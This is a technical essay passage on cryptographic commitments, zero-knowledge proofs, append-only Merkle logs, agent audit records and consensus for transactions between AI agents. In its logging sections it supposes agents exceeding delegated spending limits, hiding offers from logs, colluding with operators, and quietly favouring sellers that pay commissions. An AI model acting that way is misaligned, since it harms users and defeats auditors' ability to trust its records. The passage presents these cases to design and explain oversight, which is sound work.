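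Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages can remove this bias completely unless a majority of the parties are honest, which with two parties means both. At each point in the exchange, each agent has a result that it would announce if the other went silent. These two results are independent before the first message, so in a fair flip they agree half the time, and they always agree after the last message. Over *k* rounds the chance of agreement must rise from 1/2 to 1, so it jumps by an amount on the order of 1/*k* somewhere, and an agent that quits around that point can bias the other's result by a similar amount. A longer exchange shrinks the bias but never eliminates it. With an honest majority, the agents can hand out pieces of their secrets in advance, so the remaining agents can finish the flip if one quits.

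A deposit makes quitting expensive for A, though still possible. Suppose the seats are worth 1,000 euros to A beyond the price, and the agents flip again if A doesn't open its commitment. Once A has lost, a second flip is worth 500 euros to it on average. Suppose A has also deposited 600 euros, which go to B if A misses the deadline for opening. Refusing to open then leaves A 100 euros worse off on average than admitting defeat. In general, the deposit has to exceed half of what is at stake. An escrow agent or a smart contract can hold the money. Requiring a deposit on every commitment would also make the auctioneer's hundred fake bids costly.

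It is hard to know what is at stake for the other side. If A's principal has a customer who will pay 5,000 euros extra for those seats, a deposit of 600 will not keep A honest. Sun and colleagues consider penalties in general inadequate when rare outcomes bring very large gains, and they mention a $20 million loss that came from exploiting such an imbalance. An agent also forfeits its deposit if its server crashes at the wrong moment, so the deadline should leave time for a restart.

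### Proving something about a hidden statement

Sometimes the other party needs to know one fact about a sealed statement before it is opened, for example that a bid meets the reserve price. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that fact without revealing anything else about the statement. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a cheating one almost never does.

This sounds impossible, but one classic method needs only hash commitments. Suppose an airport's agent tells an airline's agent that it can fit all of tomorrow's flights onto three gates without putting two overlapping flights at the same gate. It does not want to reveal its plan, which shows how it treats the airline's competitors. They can proceed as follows:

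1. The airport's agent assigns the colours red, green and blue to the three gates at random. It commits separately to the colour of each flight's gate, with a fresh *r* each time.
2. The airline's agent picks one pair of overlapping flights at random.
3. The airport's agent opens those two commitments and no others.
4. The airline's agent checks that the two colours differ.
5. They repeat this many times, with newly shuffled colours and new commitments.

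If the airport has no workable plan, at least one overlapping pair must share a colour in every round. With 50 overlapping pairs, the airline has at least a 1/50 chance of catching the deception in each round. The airport's chance of escaping detection for 1,000 rounds is at most (49/50)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than two in a billion. If the plan does work, the airline sees only two different colours in random order each round, which it could have written down itself, so it learns that a plan exists but gets no help in finding it.

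Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this method in 1986 for colourings of maps and networks. They also showed that it works for any claim with a short, checkable proof, because such claims translate into colouring problems. "There are an *m* of at least 3,000 and an *r* such that H(*m*, *r*) = *c*" is a claim of this kind, so A can prove that its sealed bid meets a reserve price of 3,000 euros. Modern systems replace the thousand rounds with one short message, and developers use them to prove which model produced an output.

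The proof applies only to the sealed number and doesn't show that the number is accurate. An agency's agent can prove that it has committed to a budget above 5,000 euros even if it made up the budget. The proof is more useful if a bank has signed the account balance, because the agent can then prove that it holds a bank-signed balance above 5,000 euros without disclosing the balance or the account.

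### A sealed statement is not a promise

When A opens its bid of 4,200 euros, B and the airline know that A chose this number before it saw B's. However, the commitment does not force A to pay. If A's principal has changed its mind, the airline has good evidence that A broke its bid, but it has not been paid.

A binding promise, which is what game theorists mean by a commitment, would make A pay. Sun and colleagues define this kind of commitment as an enforcement that can change incentives when others know about it. It works because the other side knows about it before acting, which makes it nearly the opposite of a cryptographic commitment, whose content is concealed until later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who seals the message "I will cooperate" gives the other player no reason to cooperate, because the other player cannot read the message and the sender can still defect after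 opening it.

The two can work together. The deposit in the coin flip enforces one action, opening the commitment, and the airline could demand a larger deposit that it keeps if the winner does not pay. But whoever holds the deposit does the enforcing. So when a developer says that an AI agent "commits" to a course of action, it is worth asking whether anything happens if the agent does something else.

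### What the opponent must be unable to compute

Even the guarantees about statements assume an opponent with limited computing power, because no commitment can be both hiding and binding against one with unlimited power. If *c* reveals nothing about the bid, then some *r* must exist that opens *c* as 3,901 instead of 4,200, and an A with unlimited power could find it. If no such *r* exists, a B with unlimited power could search until it found the only bid that fits *c*.

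Designers can choose which side to protect more strongly. Binding usually has to last only until the commitment is opened, which may be an hour later, but a losing bidder may want its prices to stay secret for years. It then makes sense to use a scheme whose hiding does not depend on the opponent's computing power.

In practice, both properties rest on problems that nobody, as far as is known, can solve fast enough. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI systems might soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking an *m* and *r* against *c* is quick, so a practical method for solving all such problems would let someone open sealed bids and forge signatures too. The question remains open, and a proof that P equals NP need not provide a method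 that is fast in practice.

### What AI companies found

Particular algorithms are the more immediate concern. On 2 December 2026, US agencies including the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, reported the AI companies' discoveries. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the algorithms affected.

A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research on lattices. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

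Cryptographers have tried to work out the rest from NSA guidance issued the same day as the US statement. It lists algorithms for operators of national security systems to look for, including EdDSA signatures and all elliptic curves except two larger ones. Many modern signatures are based on elliptic curves because they allow short keys. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026).

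These are inferences. As Matishak and Martin point out, the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and none of them is currently approved for US national security systems. The list could partly restate existing policy. Still, Valsorda's reading fits the unusual urgency, and the suspect curves matter a lot to agents. Bitcoin and Ethereum sign transactions with a 256-bit curve, as does much of the software that signs web messages. Many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs also use curves of about this size, and anyone who broke those curves could "prove" false claims.

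Anthropic's lattice results of 30 November concern the signatures meant to replace these. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes cryptography faster. Its running time grows far more slowly than that of earlier attacks as one dimension of the lattice increases. But ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature standard, keeps that dimension fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, and even they are hopelessly impractical. The group expects the new method to improve, but it is unclear whether it will ever become effective at the sizes in use.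 On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

An earlier result shows how quickly AI can weaken a newer design. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed the attack in about 60 hours, and that the attack reduced the estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million. The two larger versions remained impractical to attack, and no production system used HAWK.

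None of the published findings concerns a hash function such as SHA-256, and the list of suspect algorithms that Valsorda quotes from the NSA guidance includes no hash functions. On present evidence, hash commitments are safer than the signatures that show who made them. This is a little less certain because the agencies have said nothing about the affected algorithms.

### Keeping old records convincing

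The distinction between signatures and hashes matters most for records that someone may need years later. The consequences depend on what an attacker learns to do:

| New ability | Signed quote from 2026 | Hash commitment from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out secret keys from public ones | Anyone can forge quotes and date them 2026 | Still hides and binds, but the signature on *c* no longer shows who sent it |
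| Find two inputs with the same hash | Safe, unless someone could already do this in 2026 | Safe, unless the sender could already do this in 2026 |
| Find a second input for an existing hash | The old signature may fit a different quote | The sender may be able to open *c* as something else |

The middle row shows why old hashes tend to remain reliable. To cheat with two inputs that have the same hash, the sender must prepare both before publishing it. Researchers produced such pairs for the older hash functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, but finding an input to match an existing hash remained impractical.

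Signatures hold up less well over time, but the owner of a record can renew them. Suppose an airline signed a quote in 2026 using a 256-bit elliptic curve. In January 2027 the agency hashes the quote together with its signature and has an independent timestamping service sign that hash and the date with a newer algorithm. If forging the old signatures becomes easy in 2033, an arbitrator can still see that this one existed in January 2027. One new signature over the hash of an entire archive can cover every record in it. The agency must repeat the process before the newer algorithm weakens, and it must keep the original documents, because it can't compute their hashes under a stronger function from the old hashes alone.

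Renewal only helps if it happens before forgery becomes possible, and outsiders do not know when that is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the US government for not saying which algorithms are weak. An arbitrator in 2033 may have to decide whether anyone could have forged the airline's signature in January 2027. If Whitehouse is right about criminals, a forgery in an ordinary refund dispute is very unlikely, but uncertainty about when forgery becomes possible is a good reason to renew important records now.

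An archive can use SLH-DSA for the new signature. This is the other quantum-resistant signature standard that the US approved in 2024, and it avoids both curves and lattices because it relies only on hash functions. Its signatures take up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. That size is a nuisance when every message in a fast negotiation must be signed, but it hardly matters for one signature a day. CIRG also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. If a record carries both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, and the verifier requires both, a forger has to break both schemes.

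Agents' software should also make algorithms easy to replace, a property engineers call cryptographic agility. Each message can name the algorithm used to sign it, but the recipient needs its own list of acceptable algorithms, or an attacker can name the weakest. Valsorda points out that upgrading authentication is hard because a system is secure only once it no longer accepts any vulnerable keys. If the airline moves to ML-DSA but the agency's agent still accepts the airline's old elliptic-curve key, someone who breaks that key can issue quotes in the airline's name.

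## Append-only logs of what agents said and did

A new signature or timestamp can keep a single quote convincing for years, but a dispute over a flight usually depends on a sequence of messages. The company that stores them can delete, reorder or rewrite them after a complaint arrives. *EP Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF on evidence about agents' actions, accepts ordinary logs for agents that stay within one trusted organisation. If another organisation bears the consequences, however, a log the operator controls is not by itself evidence against a dishonest operator. An append-only log lets outsiders detect changes without trusting the operator.

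### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose the airline logs eight messages about a booking, and the agency notes the last hash, h₈. If the airline later changes entry 3 from "business" to "economy", h₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. The airline can quickly recompute them all, but the new h₈ will not match the agency's note. The protection therefore depends on someone outside the airline holding a recent hash, since otherwise the airline could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

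Hash chains are also slow to check. To show that entry 3 belongs to the chain ending in h₈, the airline must supply h₂ and everything it logged after entry 3. Even if the chain covers only the hashes of the entries, a proof for an entry in the middle of a million-entry log is about 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs much less. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. That hash is the root, which the operator signs and publishes. If the eight entries have the hashes *a* to *h*, the tree looks like this:

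| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | *abcdefgh* = H(*abcd*, *efgh*) |
| Groups of four | *abcd* = H(*ab*, *cd*) and *efgh* = H(*ef*, *gh*) |
| Pairs | *ab* = H(*a*, *b*), and likewise *cd*, *ef* and *gh* |
| Entries | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, *g*, *h* |

Suppose the agency has a copy of entry 3 and the signed root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the operator sends three hashes, *d*, *ab* and *efgh*, along with the entry's position. This is an inclusion proof, and the agency checks it as follows:

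1. It hashes its copy of entry 3 to get *c*.
2. It hashes *c* with *d* to get *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* with *cd* to get *abcd*.
4. It hashes *abcd* with *efgh* and compares the result with the signed root.

If the agency's copy differs from the logged entry by even one character, the last comparison fails. To fake a proof, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The agency also can't read the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

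Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof is under a kilobyte.

### Showing that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log today, but not that yesterday's entries are still there. To show that, the operator supplies a consistency proof, which links an old root to a new one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie et al., 2021) specifies both kinds of proof for logs of web certificates.

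Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was H(*abcd*, *ef*), because the last pair had no partner yet. The operator sends the agency *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*, and the agency makes two calculations:

- H(*abcd*, *ef*) should equal Monday's root.
- H(*abcd*, H(*ef*, *gh*)) should equal Tuesday's root.

If both match, the two trees have the same first six entries, since *abcd* and *ef* cover all six. For a log with a million entries, a consistency proof is about as short as an inclusion proof.

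A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. If the airline runs the log itself, it could show the agency a tree in which entry 3 is an order for business class, and show the user's agent a tree in which entry 3 is an order for economy. Each tree has its own signed root, and every proof passes within its tree, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. If they compare roots, they find two different ones for a log of eight entries, both signed by the airline, and can show these to anyone as proof that the airline broke the rules.

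Most readers of a log have no contact with each other, so independent witnesses can compare its roots for them. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. It does not need to read any entries.

Suppose readers accept a root only if at least three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. In general, if readers require *t* of *n* signatures, an operator needs at least 2*t* − *n* dishonest witnesses to maintain two histories. Requiring four of five would raise that number from one to three, but the log would then stall whenever two witnesses were offline.

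### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have relied on Merkle-tree logs for years. They trust many companies to issue web certificates for any domain. If one of these companies mistakenly gave an impostor a certificate for the airline's website, the airline might never find out. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible:

1. The issuing company submits each certificate to several public logs.
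2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate.
3. Browsers reject certificates that come without enough receipts.
4. The operators add the certificates to their trees and regularly sign new roots.
5. Independent monitors download the entries, recompute the roots and compare them with the signed ones. Domain owners search the entries for certificates that they did not order.

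Before Certificate Transparency existed, misissued certificates usually went unnoticed, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021). The system has since led to the distrust of several certificate companies.

Certificate logging is helped by two features that agents' messages lack. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an issuer can't leave a certificate out of the logs and still have it work. A quote from an airline's agent works just as well unlogged, unless the recipient insists on a log receipt. Certificates are also public, so a domain's owner can search the logs for its own name, whereas most messages between agents are confidential.

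### How one bit ruined a log

On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitoring service raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The root that the service had computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The certificate at that position was intact, but its hash was missing from the tree. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that changing a single bit produced the hash in the tree. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray. O'Brien (2021) wrote in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that there was no evidence of fault on DigiCert's part.

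DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not change the entry to fit the wrong hash, because finding data that produce a given hash is infeasible. Correcting the hash would have required it to sign a second root for a log size that already had one, which is what a dishonest operator with two histories does. On the log policy mailing list, Ayer contrasted this with an earlier problem in a log called Nimbus 2018, where the operator could change the entries it returned to match the signed root.

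Chrome retired Yeti 2022, effective 21 July. Existing certificates continued to work because browsers required receipts from more than one log, and only one of those logs still had to be in good standing. According to Ayer, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, and none of those failures affected web users.

Agents' records need the same kind of redundancy, preferably across different operators. In September 2022 DigiCert reported unrecoverable database failures in several of its logs, and DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that they would be retired together. A record with receipts from only those logs would have lost all its backing at once.

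Errors in a log can also be subtler than a failed proof. Gable (2022) reported in *Oak 2022* that, after trouble with a database migration, another log had served a few entries with timestamps days or weeks too late. Such an error could decide a dispute over when the airline sent a quote. A dated signature from an independent witness is better evidence, because it shows that the entry existed by that date, whatever timestamp the log's operator gave it.

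### An architecture for agents' records

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency in an architecture called SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Instead of a certificate, anyone can submit a signed statement, and the log's operator returns a receipt that ties the statement to a position in the log. The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz applies this to agents. It defines four types of record:

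| Record | What it captures | Who writes it | Flight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies, approvals and refusals | The user's software | "Find me a cheap flight, economy, at most €200" |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, with its limits | The agent that passes it on | The user's agent allows the agency's agent to spend €200 on an economy ticket |
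| Authorization transition | Changes in permission, such as grants, cancellations and expiry | No fixed author; in the draft's example, a user's approval causes the change | The user raises the limit to €210 |
| Action | What an agent did, captured where it took effect | The agent | The agency's agent orders a ticket from the airline |

The airline's booking system also keeps its own record of the order it received. The draft calls this a service record but leaves it out of the four types. This record may be the most useful, because it shows the request as it arrived and does not rely on the agent's account.

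All the records for one booking carry the same trace number, and each names the record that led to it. In the flight case, an auditor can put them in order and look for the first mismatch:

- If the user asked for economy and the user's agent passed on authority without that limit, the fault lies with the user's agent.
- If the limit reached the agency's agent and it ordered business class anyway, the fault lies with the agency. The agency may reply that the user approved the change, but then the user's own records should contain the approval.
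- If the agency's action record and the airline's service record both show an order for economy, and the ticket is for business class, the fault lies with the airline.
- If the agency's record shows economy and the airline's shows business, at least one record is wrong. A copy of the order with the agency's signature would settle which.

An auditing service, separate from the user, the agents and the airline, puts the records into a standard form, signs them with its own key and registers them in a log. Kühlewind and Birkholz require this separation because an agent's records of its own actions are useful but cannot convince a third party. They also allow a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. This requires more trust in the agents' operators, though the user's side still holds copies that the agency cannot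 secretly edit.

The draft uses attestation, which is signed evidence of which program produced a record, to check that the record is authentic, and it uses the log to check that the record existed when claimed. A record can pass one check and fail the other. The airline's genuine software could write a record in August of a quote that it supposedly sent in March. The record would be authentic, but its receipt would date from August. An impostor could also forge a record in March and register it the same day, and the log would correctly show that the forgery existed in March.

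Overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping such records. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a hash-chained ledger in which both parties sign the record of each interaction. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents that called real language models, the whole scheme, which also checks agents' certificates, added less than 0.02% overhead. It is probably harder to get companies to agree on formats and on who runs the auditing service.

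### Unsolved problems and the draft's standing

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve:

- **A service that refuses to record.** If the airline keeps no record of the orders it receives, the auditor has only the agency's account of what it ordered.
- **Collusion across all roles.** If the operators of the agents, the airline's system and the auditing service cooperate, they can produce a consistent set of records for a booking that went quite differently.
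- **The alignment of the model.** An agent may favour sellers that pay its developer a commission. It can record every step accurately and stay within the user's limits while choosing a worse flight.

The architecture is also meant for use after the event. It helps the user get a refund for a business-class ticket but does not stop the purchase.

The proposal is at an early stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject, aiming to form a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan mentions among the identity discussions there. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It allotted half an hour for open discussion of the scope and proposed charter, followed by questions to the participants.

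The draft is still an individual submission without formal standing, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless the authors renew it. Its field names are placeholders. A company that wants auditable agents now can adopt the general design but should expect to change its record formats later.

### Events that nobody logged

Omission is the main weakness of all these logs. A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is present, and a consistency proof can show that nobody removed it later. Neither can show that every event has an entry. If an airline's agent makes twelve offers and logs eleven, all the proofs will pass. Numbering the entries does not help, because the agent can leave the twelfth offer unnumbered.

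One remedy is to refuse anything unlogged, as browsers do. The agency's agent could reject any quote without a log receipt, so the airline could not trade with it off the record. Nelson's draft on agent delegation receipts applies a similar idea to the start of a task. The user signs a record of what the agent may do, and the record goes into an append-only log before the agent starts running, so the agent's operator cannot invent broader permissions afterwards. Both methods depend on the log, so an outage can halt trade unless the recipient accepts receipts from several logs. They also fail if both parties want to keep a deal secret, as two sellers fixing prices would.

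Another remedy is to compare records that different parties made of the same event. The airline's sale should appear as the agency's purchase and as a payment at the bank. Suppose the airline hides *k* sales, each sale has a counterpart record that someone else keeps, and an auditor compares each counterpart with the airline's log with probability *q*, independently of the others. The airline escapes detection only if the auditor misses all *k* sales, so the probability of detecting at least one is

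1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If an auditor checks a fifth of the records (*q* = 0.2) and an airline hides ten sales (*k* = 10), the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. So the auditor will usually catch an airline that hides sales routinely. But the chance of catching a single hidden sale is only 20%, so if the airline keeps its gain when caught, the fine has to exceed five times that gain to deter it. It makes sense to compare every large transaction and only a sample of the small ones.

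The 89% depends on the independence assumption, which can fail in several ways:

- **The same party controls both records.** If the airline owns the agency, it can remove the sale from both sets of books. The probability of detection is then zero, however many sales it hides.
- **The auditor checks in blocks.** Suppose the auditor picks one agency in five and compares all of its records. If all ten hidden sales went through one agency, the chance of detection is 20%, because the ten comparisons are really one.
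- **The airline can predict the sample.** If the auditor always checks the first week of the month, the airline can hide sales in the other weeks. The auditor should therefore draw the sample at random after the log for that period is closed.

Counterparts may also be missing for ordinary reasons. If only a random half of the hidden sales have counterparts, the effective value of *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten hidden sales falls to 65%. An auditor should therefore measure what share of known transactions have usable counterparts before quoting a detection rate.

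A mismatch does not show whether the airline hid a sale or the agency invented a purchase. Signatures from both parties, as in Zhou's ledger, help because the agency cannot produce the airline's signature on a sale that never took place. Each agent should get the other's signature before paying or delivering, since the other has less reason to sign afterwards.

### What a log reveals

A complete record of an agent's work may contain the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and the data its tools returned. For a flight booking, this might include a passport number and a medical reason for travelling. An append-only log makes a leak worse because nobody can remove the entry unnoticed. A person's legal right to have data erased is also hard to reconcile with a log that must keep everything.

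The usual remedy is to register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere under access controls. In a dispute, the user gives the auditor the message, and the auditor hashes it and checks the inclusion proof. To erase the data, the company deletes the content and leaves the hash in the log.

Others could guess a short or predictable message from its plain hash, so the agent should register a commitment instead, as with a sealed bid. When it erases the content, it should erase the random number used in the commitment too. Zhou's ledger also stores only cryptographic commitments.

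Even then, the log reveals when something happened. If a clinic's agent and an insurer's agent each register an entry within the same second, several times a day, an observer can guess that they are dealing with each other. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the information linking the records can reveal roughly how many steps a task took, which agents took part and how the work branched. They suggest that agents encrypt the linking numbers so that only a particular auditor can read them, or use a different number with each service. They also suggest that an agent at a company's boundary replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless identifier that only the company can trace back.

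Batching log entries hides more information. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, suggests that agents sign their entries and optionally hash them in batches, for example with Merkle trees, before committing them to a shared ledger. An agent that registers one batch hash a day doesn't reveal how many messages it sent or when. However, the log then proves only that a message existed by the end of the day, and the agent's operator can alter or drop entries until the batch is registered. In the flight booking example, a daily batch could not show whether a quote came before or after a price change at noon.

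Logging only hashes also gives up part of what makes Certificate Transparency effective. The airline can search public logs for certificates it never ordered, but a user cannot search a list of hashes for purchases an agent made without permission. Someone with access to the messages has to look for those purchases. Anyone who may need a message as evidence also has to keep a copy of it and its random number. If the airline holds the only copy of its quote and loses it, the logged hash is no use to the user.

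## Blockchains and smart contracts

The operator of a log decides which entries it accepts and in what order. Witnesses can catch an operator that keeps two histories, but they cannot make it accept an entry, and the log stops growing if the operator shuts down. A blockchain removes this dependence on one operator, because its computers agree on a single order of entries and can carry on when some of them fail or cheat.

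The order of entries matters when they conflict. Suppose an agency's agent has 200 euros in a digital account and signs two 200-euro payments, one to airline X and one to airline Y. If everyone agrees that the payment to X came first, it succeeds and the payment to Y fails for lack of funds.

### How computers agree on an order

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, described a method that works over ordinary internet connections. "Byzantine" faults are arbitrary ones, including deliberate lies. With four computers keeping the accounts, of which at most one is faulty, the method goes roughly as follows:

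1. *Propose.* One computer, the primary, gives the payment to X the number 57 and sends this proposal to the other three.
2. *Prepare.* Each of the three checks the signatures and makes sure that it has not accepted a different entry as number 57. It then tells all the others that it accepts the proposal.
3. *Commit.* A computer that holds the proposal and two matching acceptances announces that it is ready to commit.
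4. *Execute.* A computer that has three such announcements, which may include its own, makes the payment. The payment to Y gets number 58 and fails.
5. *Reply.* The agency's agent waits for two matching replies. At most one computer is faulty, so at least one of the two replies is honest.

If the primary stops responding, the other computers replace it with the next one in line. A log with a single operator has no other operator to take over.

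This method needs *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so 100 computers can tolerate 33. A computer cannot wait for all 100 replies, because the 33 faulty computers may never answer, so it has to act on 67. But the 33 missing replies may come from honest computers with slow connections, in which case the 67 replies include 33 from faulty computers and 34 from honest ones, still a majority. With 34 faulty computers, a computer would have to act on 66 replies, of which as few as 32 might be honest.

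The bound depends on how reliably messages arrive and, in some cases, on whether the computers sign them:

| Message delays | Signatures | Faulty computers that 100 can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Known maximum | Yes | 49 |
| Known maximum | No | 33 |
| Maximum exists but is unknown, or holds only from some unknown time on | Yes or no | 33 |
| No maximum at all | Yes or no | None, unless the computers make random choices |

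*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) showed that unforgeable signatures let non-faulty computers agree on one sender's message, however many computers are faulty. That result assumes that messages arrive on time. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) explains that when every computer starts with its own view of the answer, signatures raise the share of faulty computers that can be tolerated only to just under half. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) proved that signatures do not improve the one-third limit when delays are uncertain. The same limit applies to a service that only hands out timestamps in order, according to *On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026). A signature cannot stop a faulty computer from returning to an earlier state and acting as if it had never answered anyone.

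Designers of internet systems usually plan for uncertain delays, because an attacker can slow messages more easily than take over a computer. Castro and Liskov's method never produces two conflicting orderings, however slow the network is, but it makes progress only if messages eventually get through.

The bound also depends on computers failing independently. If 40 of the 100 run the same software and it has a security hole, one attacker can take over all 40. Castro and Liskov recommend different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators for each computer. They also warn that a user with permission to write to the shared record can fill it with garbage, which every honest computer will copy. The method doesn't keep data confidential either, since the computers need to read the data to process it.

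All this works for a fixed group of known members. Bitcoin and Ethereum let anyone join, so giving each computer one vote would not work, because one party could run thousands of them under different names. Bitcoin instead gives participants influence in proportion to their computing work, and Ethereum in proportion to the money they deposit. Ethereum treats an entry as final once holders of two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. A Bitcoin entry becomes steadily harder to reverse but is never strictly final.

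### When a witnessed log is enough

A survey by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, says that the important question is which trust problems between agents require decentralised verification. In the flight case, few of them do:

| What the agents need | What is enough |
|---|---|
| To prove later what a quote said and whose key signed it | A signature and a copy of the quote |
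| To prove that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since | A witnessed log |
| To settle which agency gets the last seat | The airline's own database, plus a witnessed log if the agencies suspect favouritism |
| To prevent double spending when nobody accepts anyone else as keeper of the accounts | A blockchain |
| To hold deposits from two strangers who trust no common escrow agent | A smart contract |

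A witnessed log protects against conflicting histories about as well as a blockchain. If readers require signatures from 67 of 100 witnesses, an operator needs 34 dishonest witnesses to maintain two histories. The same number of dishonest computers out of 100 would defeat Castro and Liskov's scheme. A blockchain is useful when the parties have to settle a conflict before they act and cannot agree on anyone to settle it. If they can detect the conflict afterwards and take it to an arbitrator, a blockchain is mostly overhead.

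Even payment systems do not always need to put all payments in one order. If each account has a single owner, the system only needs to put each owner's payments in order, because it makes no difference whether another owner's payment comes before or after them. *Payment Does Not Imply Consensus (For Distributed Payment Systems)* (2021) makes this point in its title.

The number of messages grows quickly with the number of computers. The first three steps above take 24 messages with four computers and 19,800 with 100, because nearly every computer sends two messages to every other one. However, one round of messages can cover a whole batch of entries, and Castro and Liskov's file storage service was only 3% slower than a standard one without copies. Three airlines and a regulator could run such a system with little overhead, whereas a public blockchain has thousands of computers storing and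 processing every entry.

Convenience is another reason to use a blockchain. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an AI agent cannot simply open a bank account, because banks have to identify their customers, but software can already control an address on a public blockchain. Gong adds that this does not make blockchain finance safer. Easier access may well be why many experiments with paying agents take place on blockchains, but it does not show that blockchains help agents trust each other.

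### A contract that pays on delivery

A smart contract, which moves money only when its conditions are met, could have helped the user who received a business-class ticket instead of a cheap one. Suppose the user's agent wants a refundable economy ticket from Lisbon to Vienna for 200 euros, and the agency's agent promises to get one by Thursday at 18:00:

1. *Agree.* The agents settle on a program that contains the price, the deadline, the conditions for the ticket and the public key of whoever will report the delivery.
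2. *Deposit.* The user's agent pays in 200 euros in digital coins, and the agency's agent pays in 60. If either fails to pay within an hour, the program returns the other's money.
3. *Deliver.* The agency's agent buys the ticket from the airline.
4. *Report.* The airline's booking system signs a statement that it has issued a matching ticket and sends it to the program.
5. *Release.* The program checks the signature and pays 260 euros to the agency, which is the price plus its own deposit.
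6. *Forfeit.* If no valid report has arrived by the deadline, the program pays the 260 euros to the user.

Neither agent can take its money back early, and the agency does not have to trust the user to pay after delivery. The deposit also makes the agency's promise to deliver binding, up to a point. If the ticket costs 170 euros, the agency earns 30 by delivering and loses its 60-euro deposit by not delivering. If the fare rises to 250 euros, the agency loses 50 by delivering, which is still better than losing 60. Above 260 euros, it does better to forfeit the deposit, and the user gets the original 200 euros back plus 60 towards a more expensive ticket.

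A larger deposit would hold the agency to its promise at higher fares, but the agency would tie up more money for each booking and would probably charge for that. The terms also need to cover failures that are nobody's fault, because as written the agency forfeits 60 euros if the airline's reporting system is down on Thursday evening.

### Who reports the delivery

The program can read the accounts on its own blockchain, the messages that agents send it and the approximate time, but it cannot check for itself whether a ticket exists. For that it needs an oracle, a source that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. In the example, the oracle is the airline's booking system. If it reports a ticket that does not exist, the user will lose 200 euros even if everything else works.

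Some exchanges need no oracle. A smart contract can swap one digital coin for another in a single step, because it has access to both. It can also pay whoever reveals data with a given hash. For example, a seller could send the buyer an encrypted report, and the contract could release the payment once the seller publishes the decryption key that matches a hash stored beforehand. But the contract cannot check the quality of the report.

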